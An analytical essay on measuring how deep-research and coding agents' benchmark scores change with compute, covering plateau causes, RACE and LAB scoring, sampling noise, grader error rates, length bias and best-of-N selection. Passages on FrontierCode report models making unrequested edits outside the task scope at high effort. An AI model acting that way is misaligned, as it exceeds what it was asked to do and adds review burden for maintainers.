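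Fable 5.1's pass rate on the correctness criteria kept rising with effort, but the model also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. FrontierCode counts any change outside the scope of the task as a failure, even a helpful one. The model made fewer of these changes when Anthropic instructed it to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments and documentation.

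A report can suffer from the same problem. An agent at max effort might calculate the cost per dose more accurately but then add four pages on warehouse refrigeration that the procurement lead never asked for. On FrontierCode, the separate correctness results showed that the model's correctness was still improving. Separate DRACO scores for factual accuracy, analysis, presentation and citations at each effort level would show which aspects of a report were still improving, but Anthropic's effort curves combine them into a single score.

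## What a flat score can mean

Suppose an agent writes the cold-chain report with 1M tokens and scores 80%, then writes it again with 4M tokens and still scores 80%. If there was little left to find, the extra research just confirmed what the first report said, and the operator should save the money and use 1M tokens. If the agent couldn't make use of the larger budget, the operator should change the agent. If the second report is better in ways the scoring method doesn't measure, the operator should change the scoring.

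### Telling the three causes apart

| Cause of the plateau | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The task holds little more to find | An expert or a different agent, given more time, finds nothing important that the report missed |
| The agent can't use more budget | The agent stops early or repeats itself, while another researcher finds more on the same request |
| The scale can't register improvement | An expert corrects and extends the report, and its score hardly changes |

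A score can stay flat because the agent didn't use the extra compute it was allowed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro whose budget was raised from 30 tool calls to 100. Its average number of searches rose only from 13.77 to 14.24, and its accuracy barely changed. The agent ran much the same queries at either budget and stopped at the first plausible answer. Its accuracy appears to plateau when plotted against budget, even though the two points nearly coincide when plotted against searches.

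An agent that leaves budget unspent may also have finished the job. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent on 258 questions that it answered from a large database of linked facts. Raising the cap from 10 tool calls to 30 cut the number of runs that ran out of budget from 118 to 11. Accuracy rose steeply over that range and then levelled off, and the agent settled at about 13 turns per question even when the cap allowed more. When so few runs reach the cap, raising it further can't change much. If most runs had still been hitting the cap while accuracy stayed flat, the agent would have been using the extra calls without making progress.

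The number of runs that hit the cap doesn't show whether the agent stopped because it had finished or because it gave up. Its training can offer a clue. *DR Tulu* (2025) tested a small research agent on four benchmarks of long answers, with caps from 1 to 15 tool calls. Scores typically levelled off at about five calls, though one version sometimes improved up to ten. During training, the agent had made three or four calls per request, so the plateau probably reflects a learned habit rather than a lack of further useful information on the web. Zhu and colleagues' two agents peaked at different numbers of turns on the same questions, which also suggests that the limit came from the agents rather than the web.

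To test the scale, someone has to deliberately improve a report and have it graded again. An expert could, for example, correct the wrong running time and add the notice about the closed workshop in Abidjan. If the score doesn't change, then a flat score after the agent's own longer research is not evidence that the research was useless.

An average score can also flatten for several reasons at once. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on legal requests and 58.1% on needle-in-a-haystack requests. More research could add at most 9.8 points to the legal score, so a flat average might combine one domain where the score is already near the maximum with another where the agent has room to improve but doesn't.

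Sometimes a fault in the scoring software causes a flat score. Until mid-2026, Anthropic had its models put tags around their DRACO reports to mark for the grader where each one began and ended. At high reasoning effort, models occasionally left out the tags, and complete reports were scored as if they were empty. If this happened to 3 reports in 100, an average of 80% would fall to 77.6%, which could easily cancel the benefit of the extra effort. Anthropic used the tags for Opus 4.8's DRACO results. For Opus 5, it had the models write their reports to a file instead, and control runs showed that this recovered the lost scores.

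### The highest score a reference allows

RACE divides a report's mark by the sum of that mark and the reference report's mark, so even a perfect report scores well below 100%. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 10/18, or 55.6%. A report that improves from 8 to 9 gains half the marks it was missing, but its score only rises from 50.0% to 52.9%.

The ceiling depends on the quality of the reference:

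| Reference's mark | Score of a report one mark better | Score of a perfect report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.8% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| 8 | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| 9 | 52.6% | 52.6% |

A benchmark that replaces its old references with stronger ones therefore lowers the maximum score an agent can get. The practical maximum is probably lower than the table suggests, because graders may rarely give a perfect mark. If a grader gives every competent report between 7 and 9, those reports can only score between 46.7% and 52.9% against a reference graded 8.

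Anyone who knows the reference's mark can undo this compression by calculating the report's mark as the reference's mark × score ÷ (1 − score). Du and colleagues suggest reading RACE scores of 45 and 50 like human scores of 90 and 100, but the formula implies a wider gap. Against a reference with a mark of 8, a score of 45% means a mark of 6.5, which is 82% of the reference's mark rather than 90%. With the same reference, the 53.05 that *FS-Researcher* reached after ten rounds would mean a mark of about 9.0. Further rounds could then add at most one mark, or 2.5 points of score, so a plateau at that height would be weak evidence that more research had stopped helping.

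DRACO doesn't compress scores this way. A report can score 100% unless some criteria are mistaken, impossible to meet or in conflict with each other.

### Meeting most criteria and meeting all of them

Results from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) show another kind of progress that averages hide. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released LAB in May 2026. In each task, the agent gets the files of a legal matter and a short request like one a partner might send an associate, and it produces a memo or another document. A grader marks the document against criteria that experts wrote.

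Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,235 of these tasks at max effort, five times each. On average, the model met 89.01% of the criteria. It met all the criteria on 9.62% of the tasks, and LAB counts only those tasks as complete. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the reason for this rule is that a memo that catches eight of ten material risks isn't 80% useful, because one missed risk could make the deal fail.

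Part of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities. The median task has 56 criteria. If the model had an 89% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 56 with a probability of 0.89^56, or 0.15%. The real rate is about 65 times as high, so these assumptions must be badly wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the average at 89% in every row.

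| Assumption | Tasks with all criteria met |
|---|---|
| Every task has 56 criteria, and failures are independent | 0.15% |
| Half the tasks have 23 criteria and half have 89 | 3.4% |
| Half the tasks are easier (96% of criteria met) and half are harder (82%) | 5.1% |
| Each task has nine issues, and all the criteria on an issue pass or fail together | 35% |
| Actual result for Opus 4.8 | 9.6% |

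Unequal numbers of criteria raise the rate, because a model has a fair chance of meeting every criterion on a short list and almost no chance on a long one. LAB's tasks range from 23 criteria to 194. But this can't fully explain the actual result, which is higher than the 6.9% that independent failures would give even if every task had only 23 criteria.

The failures must therefore cluster. They concentrate on the harder tasks, which leaves more of the easier ones with no failures. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for LAB's held-out tasks, gives an average completion rate of 30.5% for energy and natural resources, while the 44 models complete about 12% of all tasks on average. However, each practice area has only a handful of held-out tasks. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, found that a different model led in each of three groups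 of practice areas, so which tasks are easy also depends on the model.

Failures can cluster within a task too. In one task that LawNext describes, the agent reviews eight major contracts and related documents for a $458 million acquisition, looking for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The rubric has 57 criteria but covers only nine legal issues. An agent that overlooks one clause may fail separate criteria for finding it, assessing its risk and recommending a response. Overall, Opus 4.8's results look as if each task contained about 20 independent requirements, since an agent with an 89% chance of meeting each one would meet all 20 in 9.7% of tasks (0.89^20).

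One measure can look flat while the other rises, because they are sensitive at different levels of quality. Claude Opus 5 met 93.74% of the criteria on the same tasks, 4.7 points more than Opus 4.8, and completed 23.58% of the tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 4.8. (Anthropic estimates that corrections to the grading software account for 0.5 to 1 point of the gain in completed tasks.) On a chart of criteria met, there would seem to be little left to gain, but a lawyer who can only use complete documents would see a large improvement. With weaker agents, the completion rate can look flat instead. If each task has 20 independent requirements, an agent that goes from meeting 50% of them to meeting 75% still completes less than 1% of the tasks.

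A strict measure is also more vulnerable to bad criteria. On Harvey's held-out tasks, Opus 5 met 94.1% of the criteria, slightly more than on the public tasks, but completed only 11.7% of the tasks. Harvey later removed 17 criteria from the 120 held-out tasks because no agent could satisfy them. If each was in a different task, they would have made 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, while hardly affecting the average across several thousand criteria. This could explain part of the low completion rate, though the held-out tasks may also be harder, and Harvey averages the verdicts of several graders while Anthropic used one.

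The gap between the two measures remains large for the strongest models. In November 2026, Vals AI reported that Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16.3%. Gemini 4 Argon led by only 1.7 points on criteria met but by nearly 11 points on tasks completed.

Agents in LAB write legal documents from files they are given. Unlike in web research, they don't have to find sources or decide when to stop looking, so LAB's figures don't show how many DRACO reports would meet all their criteria. Requiring a DRACO report to meet them all would also be harsh, since some criteria reward useful extras that a good report could leave out. DeepSearchQA, the benchmark of complete lists, is closer to web research. Opus 4.8 scored 93.1% with partial credit for incomplete lists, and 84.8% of its lists were fully correct. This gap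 is far smaller than LAB's, probably because most of the lists have fewer parts than a legal rubric has criteria.

### Gains in points and errors removed

Whether reports level off "earlier" than short answers depends on how one measures the gains. The next table shows two invented curves.

| Tokens | Short-answer accuracy | Points gained | Errors removed | Report score | Points gained | Errors removed |
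|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 80.0% | — | — | 50% | — | — |
| 2M | 88.0% | 8.0 | 40% | 55% | 5 | 10% |
| 4M | 92.8% | 4.8 | 40% | 59% | 4 | 9% |
| 8M | 95.7% | 2.9 | 40% | 62% | 3 | 7% |

Measured in points, short answers level off faster than reports. Their gain falls by almost two thirds between the first doubling and the last, while the gain for reports falls by two fifths. Measured by the share of remaining errors removed, reports slow down but short answers don't, because each doubling removes 40% of their remaining errors. Both descriptions are correct. Points are more useful to an operator who wants to know how many more questions out of 100 the agent will answer. The share of errors removed is a better guide to whether the agent has stopped improving, since gains in points have to shrink as a score nears its maximum.

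The share of errors removed is meaningful only if it is calculated from the right maximum score. On RACE, going from 50.0% to 52.9% is 6% of the distance to 100% but 53% of the distance to the real maximum of 55.6%. For DRACO, nobody knows how far below 100% the practical maximum is, so the last few points of any curve are hard to interpret.

A curve can also look flat because of how the horizontal axis is scaled. Suppose a report gains exactly three points with every doubling of tokens. The second million tokens then adds three points, and the tenth million adds less than half a point. The curve bends sharply and seems to level off if the axis is marked in equal steps of a million tokens, but it is a straight line if each step is a doubling. The first chart is useful to a buyer who pays by the token, but short answers that improved at a constant rate per doubling would show the same bend.

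### What a hundred tasks can detect

A curve can also look flat because the test is too small to detect its slope. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the standard error of the average over 100 tasks is 15/√100, or 1.5 points, so a measured average of 80% is compatible with a true average from about 77% to 83%.

A comparison between two budgets is even less precise. If each budget were tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of 2.1 points. The true difference would have to be about 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

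Using the same tasks for both budgets makes a difference between them much easier to detect, because variation in task difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model's varying answers, and shows that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. The remaining noise comes from variation between reports on the same request and any inconsistency in the grading.

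*DR Tulu* gives a rough idea of the first. In its tests, two runs of a GPT-4.1 agent on the same case differed by an average of 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA, another benchmark of long answers. The ResearchQA difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of the variation comes from the search engine. Repeating a query almost immediately returned fewer than eight of the same top ten results, and repeating it a week later returned only six.

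The grader also marked one set of answers twice, and the average moved by only 0.16 points on HealthBench and 0.25 on ResearchQA. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 17.1 and 9.8, because averages over hundreds of cases barely change even when individual scores vary a lot. *DRACO* allows a fairer estimate. Its averages over 100 tasks had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points between grading runs, which corresponds to roughly 2 to 4 points on a single task.

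So assume that writing a report again shifts its score by a standard deviation of 8 points, and that grading it again shifts the score by 3. For one task, the variance of the average score is 8² divided by the number of reports, plus 3² divided by the total number of gradings. With 100 tasks, and if extra compute helps every task equally, this gives:

| Reports per task | Gradings per report | Standard error of each average | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
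|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 5 | 0.81 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.5 points |

Having the agent write five reports cuts the standard error by more than half, while grading one report five times barely reduces it. If the agent happened to miss the Dakar price list in that one report, all five gradings will reflect the same omission, and only new reports can show whether the agent usually finds the list.

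Anthropic's DRACO curves use one report per task, graded five times, which makes small gains hard to detect. Even with the same tasks at every effort level, an observed gain of zero between two neighbouring levels would be compatible with a true gain of about 2 points.

Repeated gradings matter more in some settings. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with images and software tools, scores varied by about one point between complete reruns and by nearly as much between gradings of the same runs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that switching to another grader model changed scores on MT-Bench's chat questions more than generating new answers did. But chat answers need no web research, so a small early difference has less chance to grow into a different answer.

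Small gains take many runs to detect, even with more tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent ten times on 500 coding tasks. According to its power analysis, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

If an operator can afford 500 reports, new tasks are usually a better use of the money than five reports on each old task. Under the assumptions above, both plans detect a uniform gain equally well, but new tasks also show whether the gain holds for other requests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for multiple-choice questions, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. But rubrics cost much more to write than multiple-choice questions, so benchmark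 designers may have to settle for repeated reports.

Comparing the lowest effort level with the highest requires no extra data and makes small gains easier to see. If each of four steps up in effort adds one point, the total gain is 4 points. A test with one report per task would probably detect that total, although it would miss most of the individual steps. Such a test can show that more effort improves report scores overall, but not the level at which they stop rising.

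## Grader errors that hide or invent a change in quality

A grader that marks a cold-chain report makes dozens of decisions and gets some wrong. It may accept a heading such as "Maintenance in Abidjan" as coverage of the subject, although the text below it names no workshop. Or it may overlook the cost per dose because the calculation is on page 11. Averaging over a hundred tasks evens out random mistakes, but not mistakes that mostly go one way or that become more frequent as an agent's reports get longer.

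### Two error rates

Let q be the true share of its criteria that a report meets. The grader accepts met criteria at rate a and wrongly accepts unmet criteria at rate b. Met criteria then contribute aq to the score and unmet ones contribute b(1 − q), so:

observed score = aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q

With a = 0.92 and b = 0.15, a report that meets 80% of its criteria scores 76.6%, and one that meets 90% scores 84.3%. The true gain of 10 points appears as 7.7 because each point of quality adds only a − b = 0.77 points to the score. A perfect report would score 92%.

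Errors are much rarer for short answers because the grader only compares a title with the title on file. If it accepted 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a 10-point gain in accuracy would appear as 9.8 points. So even if reports and short answers improved at the same rate, report scores would rise about a fifth more slowly.

Constant error rates, however, shrink every gain by the same proportion, so they can't flatten a rising curve. A grader can hide a gain completely, or show one that isn't there, only if its error rates change as the agent gets more compute. The table shows two ways this could happen.

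| Report | True share met | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 80% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 76.6% |
| Larger budget, better report | 90% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 84.3% |
| Larger budget, longer but no better | 80% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 78.6% |
| Larger budget, better but harder to grade | 90% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 76.2% |

A longer report covers more subjects, so the grader is more likely to find a passage that seems to meet a criterion the report doesn't actually meet. The resulting false gain in score equals the share of unmet criteria times the increase in b, so it is larger for weak reports. If b rises from 0.15 to 0.25, a report that meets 80% of its criteria gains 2 points, and one that meets half gains 5.

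In the last row, the report has improved by 10 points, but the grader overlooks more of what it contains. The score falls slightly.

DRACO's negative criteria partly offset the effect of a rise in b on scores, because a report loses points when the grader wrongly marks one as met. But only about a tenth of DRACO's criteria are negative.

An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true share with q = (score − b)/(a − b). It is harder to find out whether the rates differ between budgets. Experts would have to check about 250 unmet criteria at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in b from 0.15 to 0.25. A DRACO report that meets 80% of its criteria has about 8 unmet ones, so the experts would need to check all the criteria in roughly 32 reports, about 1,260 in total, per budget. That is expensive but feasible, and at least one team has already had experts check more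 criteria than that.

### How closely graders agree with experts

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three financial analysts and three models to judge whether financial research reports met particular criteria. The analysts each had about ten years of experience, and the models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across 4,052 pairs of a report and a criterion, on average, a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time, while two analysts agreed 81.1% of the time.

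A model can agree with analysts more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random mistakes than they do. Suppose each analyst is right 90% of the time, a model is right 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two analysts would then agree on 82% of verdicts, and an analyst and a model on 85%, close to the measured figures. But mistakes that the analysts and models share count as agreement, so the comparison can't reveal them, even if all six accept a supplier's exaggerated battery life.

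Combining several opinions raised agreement further. The majority verdict of the three models matched that of the three analysts 90.4% of the time. On the 2,867 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time.

Luan and colleagues also found that a grader can give different verdicts on the same report. They gave a grader a report with its whole list of criteria, often around a hundred, and ran the grading three times. The three verdicts were not all the same on 9.0% of criteria. The rate was 6.9% for following instructions and highest, at 10.0%, for insight, where the grader had to judge the quality of the analysis.

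The three graders also disagreed at least once on most criteria, giving matching verdicts on all ten reports for only 25.5% of the 14,450 candidates. Graders that usually agree can still produce a figure this low. In the comparison with analysts, the three models agreed on 84.8% of individual items, and at that rate they would agree on all ten reports for only 19% of criteria if their disagreements fell at random. Luan and colleagues discarded every criterion that produced a disagreement, though they caution that consistency doesn't prove a criterion is correct. The remaining criteria are easier to grade consistently, but the filter may have removed many that require judgment.

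In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues checked 3,695 verdicts on 12 reports against labels that people had reviewed. They scored agreement by Macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight even when one group is much larger. A perfect grader scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.893, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.865 and Qwen 3.8 Max 0.840. If reports met half their criteria, a grader with the rates assumed above (0.92 and 0.15) would score about 0.885, so those rates are realistic for a good grader.

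Huang and colleagues also had experts rate the breadth and depth of 72 reports. The average rank correlation between these ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for breadth and 0.81 for depth. However, the researchers calculated these correlations among six different agents that had answered the same request. Ranking agents with different strengths is probably easier than telling whether one agent has improved slightly with a larger budget.

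*DEER* tested whether a more detailed rubric makes a grader agree more closely with experts. Two experts in the subject had rated each of 45 reports, and five grader models marked the same reports with progressively more help. The graders first gave an overall mark, then marked separate dimensions of quality, and then applied 101 detailed criteria that were the same for every task. Finally, they also received guidance that an expert had written for the particular task, listing what an adequate report should contain.

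| What the grader had | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Consistency among graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression only | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 0.79 | — |

The detailed criteria lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.64. This drop is much smaller than the differences between the five graders, so it is weak evidence that detail does harm. The detail clearly didn't help, but expert guidance did. Marking "analytical soundness" in a cold-chain report requires knowing which temperatures spoil a vaccine, and splitting the criterion into ten smaller ones doesn't supply that knowledge.

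In the last two rows, graders with guidance had higher pairwise agreement than experts (0.84 against 0.79) but a lower correlation (0.73 against 0.81). Together with the financial reports, this suggests that a well-equipped grader is about as reliable as one additional expert, at least for deciding which of several reports is better.

That is encouraging for rankings, but it doesn't settle how much a score will distort a gain. These three invented graders all agree with experts on 90.6% of criteria when a report meets 80% of them, almost the same as the majority verdicts in Luan and colleagues' comparison:

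| a | b | Score at 80% met | Score at 90% met | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8825 | 0 | 70.6% | 79.4% | 8.8 points |
| 0.92 | 0.15 | 76.6% | 84.3% | 7.7 points |
| 0.98 | 0.39 | 86.2% | 92.1% | 5.9 points |

The lenient grader in the last row hides two fifths of the gain, yet it agrees with experts as often as the strict grader does. Most criteria are met, so mistakes on the unmet ones barely lower its agreement rate. Grader validations should therefore report a and b separately.

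A test can also measure one of the rates and leave the other unknown. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four proofs for each of the six problems in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of three models graded the proofs with rubrics and judged all 24 correct. Human experts then checked one proof per problem and gave each full marks. This confirms that the panel accepts correct proofs, but it doesn't show how often the panel would accept a flawed one, because the experts found none.

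### Judging which idea is better

The agreement is much weaker when there is little to check and the grader has to judge the merit of an idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 was better. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals on their own, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

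Researchers often disagreed too. Estimated agreement between them was 53% before the discussion and 68% after it, counting only the later judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised the estimate to 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. This is only weak evidence that it did better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of it.

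Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A grader with the same habit could overrate a research report that restates every part of a request and gives each a confident but poorly supported answer.

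A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to judge the proposals. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The researchers might have judged better with more time, and Fable 5 with more tokens and web search.

The 60% does not apply to DRACO, because a proposal describes work nobody has done, while many of DRACO's criteria name a fact the report must state. But other criteria concern trade-offs and useful advice, which are closer to what *TASTE* tests. If extra compute mainly improves an agent's judgment about which refrigeration unit to buy, the score may not reflect the improvement, even though the grader marks factual criteria well.

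### The same reports under three graders

A different way to examine graders is to hold the reports fixed and change the model that marks them. In *DRACO*, three models graded the same reports from seven systems:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% | 25.1 |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% | 27.0 |
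| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% | 27.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% | 23.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% | 26.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% | 16.6 |

Changing the grader shifts scores by 16.6 to 27.4 points and changes the order of the systems once, although Anthropic summarises the effect as 10 to 25 points with no change in order. The top four systems keep their places, but OpenAI's o3 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as grader, trails it by 9.3 with Sonnet, and is practically tied with it with GPT-5.2.

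A stable ranking helps in choosing between systems that are far apart, but it is less useful for measuring the effect of compute, where the size of a gain matters. When Perplexity replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, its agent gained 3.3 points with Gemini as the grader, 5.2 with Sonnet and 7.1 with GPT-5.2. The choice of grader would therefore greatly affect an operator's judgment of whether the new model was worth its price.

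These figures are also evidence that error rates vary between systems. If each grader had one fixed a and one fixed b for all reports, switching from Gemini to GPT-5.2 would multiply every gain by roughly the same factor. Instead, the switch more than doubled Perplexity's gain but reduced the gain between the two Claude models without Perplexity's agent from 13.1 points to 10.8. The scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between grading runs, so grading noise can't explain the difference. The graders seem to respond differently to different kinds of report, and an agent with a larger budget may write a different kind of report.

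Sonnet may also have favoured text by models from its own family. It gave the two standalone Claude models 10 to 12 more points than Gemini did, Perplexity's Claude-based agents 3 to 5 more, and the OpenAI systems slightly fewer. But GPT-5.2 didn't favour OpenAI's systems in the same way, and seven systems are too few to establish a general rule. The possible bias matters for Anthropic's DRACO results because Claude Opus 4.6 graded them. A fixed preference for Claude would raise every point on a Claude model's effort curve by a similar amount, so the slope would barely change. It would distort comparisons with other companies' models much more.

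All three graders ran with little or no reasoning. More deliberate grading might bring their scores closer together, though it would also cost more.

### Length, polish and unchecked facts

Reports tend to grow with the compute budget, so a grader that rewards length will make compute look more useful than it is. The evidence that graders do this is mixed. Anthropic's length adjustment lowered Opus 5's HealthBench score by 9.3 points, and longer reports tended to score higher in *LifeSearch*. Neither result shows how much of the extra text was useful.

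In *DRACO*, longer output did not guarantee a higher score. OpenAI's o3 generated about 25,000 tokens per task and Perplexity's best agent about 8,800, but Perplexity's agent scored 18 points higher. The previous version of that agent generated 14,300 tokens and scored 3.3 points lower than the new one. These token counts can include text outside the report, and they come from different systems. The results rule out length as the main influence on the score, but a smaller bias toward longer output could still account for much of a two-point gain from extra compute.

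Presentation is a less likely source of further gains, because agents already do well on it. In DRACO, Perplexity's best agent scored 90.3% on presentation and 67.9% on factual accuracy. Good presentation may still make a grader more likely to accept doubtful facts, particularly if the grader can't look them up.

*DEER* shows how much a report's score can depend on whether its sources are checked. A grader used the criteria and expert guidance to mark each report for qualities such as soundness and structure. A separate program then looked up the report's cited sources and tested whether they supported its claims. The table gives scores from 1 to 10 for reports that the same models wrote with and without web search.

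| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils the request | 5.08 | 4.57 | 5.54 | 5.50 |
| Sound analysis | 5.70 | 5.14 | 6.21 | 6.05 |
| Coherent structure | 6.89 | 6.15 | 7.20 | 7.13 |
| Format and style | 7.92 | 7.18 | 8.02 | 7.94 |
| Integrity of information | 2.27 | 6.92 | 2.11 | 5.57 |
| Sufficiency of information | 4.22 | 7.62 | 4.16 | 6.17 |

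The grader gave higher scores to the reports written without search on all four qualities it judged by reading. The differences are small for GPT-5.2 but between 0.5 and 0.75 points for Claude. Scores on the source checks, however, rose by two to nearly five points when the models could search. An operator who relied only on the first four rows would conclude that web research makes reports worse.

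*DEER* suggests that outside information can blur a report's argument. This is plausible because a model writing from memory can leave out points that don't fit together, while one that searches has to deal with conflicting figures. But the grader may also have accepted smooth, confident claims because it had no way to check them. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The source checks may also give a report written from memory a low mark, even where its statements are true, because it cites few usable sources.

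The standard remedy for length bias is to deduct points in proportion to a report's length, but the result depends on the size of the deduction. In the *FS-Researcher* experiment, reports grew by about 7,900 characters between three and ten rounds of research, and the score rose by 1.87 points. A deduction of 0.24 points per 1,000 characters would erase that gain. Yet the longer reports also had twice as many citations, so the deduction would penalise evidence as well as padding.

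An evaluator could estimate how much to deduct for length by padding some reports with text that adds no information and having them graded again. If the padding raises scores by two points, two points of the gain from a larger budget may come from length rather than quality. The evaluator could also set the same maximum length at every budget. The agent then has to use its extra research to choose better material, and the procurement lead gets a report of a manageable size.

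Using several graders can also help, depending on how the evaluator combines their verdicts. The next table uses the earlier error rates and assumes three graders make independent mistakes. "Padding" again means a rise in b from 0.15 to 0.25, for a report that meets 80% of its criteria.

| Rule for accepting a criterion | A true gain of 10 points appears as | Padding adds |
|---|---|---|
| One grader accepts it | 7.7 points | 2.0 points |
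| At least two of three accept it | 9.2 points | 1.9 points |
| All three accept it | 7.8 points | 0.2 points |

A majority vote measures real gains more accurately but offers almost no protection against padding. Requiring all three graders to agree, as Anthropic did for the olympiad proofs, nearly removes the false gain from padding. Scores would be much lower, but that doesn't matter when comparing budgets. Real graders share some mistakes, as Iyengar found with wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the protection would be weaker in practice.

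### High effort and lost points

In two cases from Anthropic's evaluations, extra effort lowered the score without making the work less accurate. In the DRACO tests described earlier, models at high effort sometimes left out the tags around a finished report, and the grader scored the report as if it were empty. In the formula, both a and b drop to zero for that report.

Counting the zero scores at each effort level would quickly reveal the problem. So would checking the median, since two or three zeros in a hundred scores would hardly change it.

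Anthropic's fix, grading a file that contains only the finished report, also keeps graders from giving credit for information the report leaves out. A grader that sees the agent's full transcript, including the pages the agent read, might give credit for a price that the agent found but never put in the report. Transcripts grow as agents do more research, so this error could become more common and raise scores even when the reports are no better.

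On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher effort levels its code kept getting more correct, but it lost points for making unrequested changes. Claude Opus 5 had the same problem and also scored best at medium effort, with 63.6% on the extended set and 53.4% on the main set. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered the lost performance on most of the affected tasks.

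It is debatable whether this was a grader error. FrontierCode measures whether a project could merge the code without further edits, and an unrequested change to a documentation page gives the maintainer more to review. The lower score is fair by a maintainer's standard, but it hides an improvement from someone who only wants working code. Anthropic has an interest in explaining away its models' lost points, but the official scores it published were obtained without the helpful instruction.

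DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, gives a clearer example of a grader rejecting good work. It tests code with hidden checks, which its designers often wrote with a single reference solution in mind. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures and found that some were valid solutions. Some of these did more than the task required, such as rejecting invalid inputs with an error message. If a model does this more often at high effort, a falls even though the work improves.

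A report rubric can have the same fault, as with the criterion that requires a report to recommend the closed workshop in Abidjan.

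## Choosing and revising reports with an imperfect grader

No two cold-chain reports are identical, so an operator can't choose among them by vote, as they could with answers to the bread question. The operator can instead use best-of-N, which keeps the report a grader scores highest, or merge several reports. They can also use the extra compute on one draft, by having a model criticise and revise it. All these methods depend on a model recognising what makes a report better, usually without the easy check that a verifier can run on a short answer.

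### How much picking the best report gains

Suppose an agent writes N reports on the same request. If both their true quality and the grader's errors follow normal distributions, the expected gain over a single report is:

expected gain = correlation × spread of quality × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The correlation is between the grader's scores and true quality, and the spread is the standard deviation of quality among the agent's reports on that request. The last factor is how many standard deviations above average the highest of N scores tends to be. The correlation is the fraction of that difference that reflects quality.

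The next table uses a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 4 points, and assumes that the grader's scores also have a spread of 4.

| Reports written | Expected maximum | True gain | Gain in the grader's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 64 | 2.34 | 4.7 points | 9.4 points |

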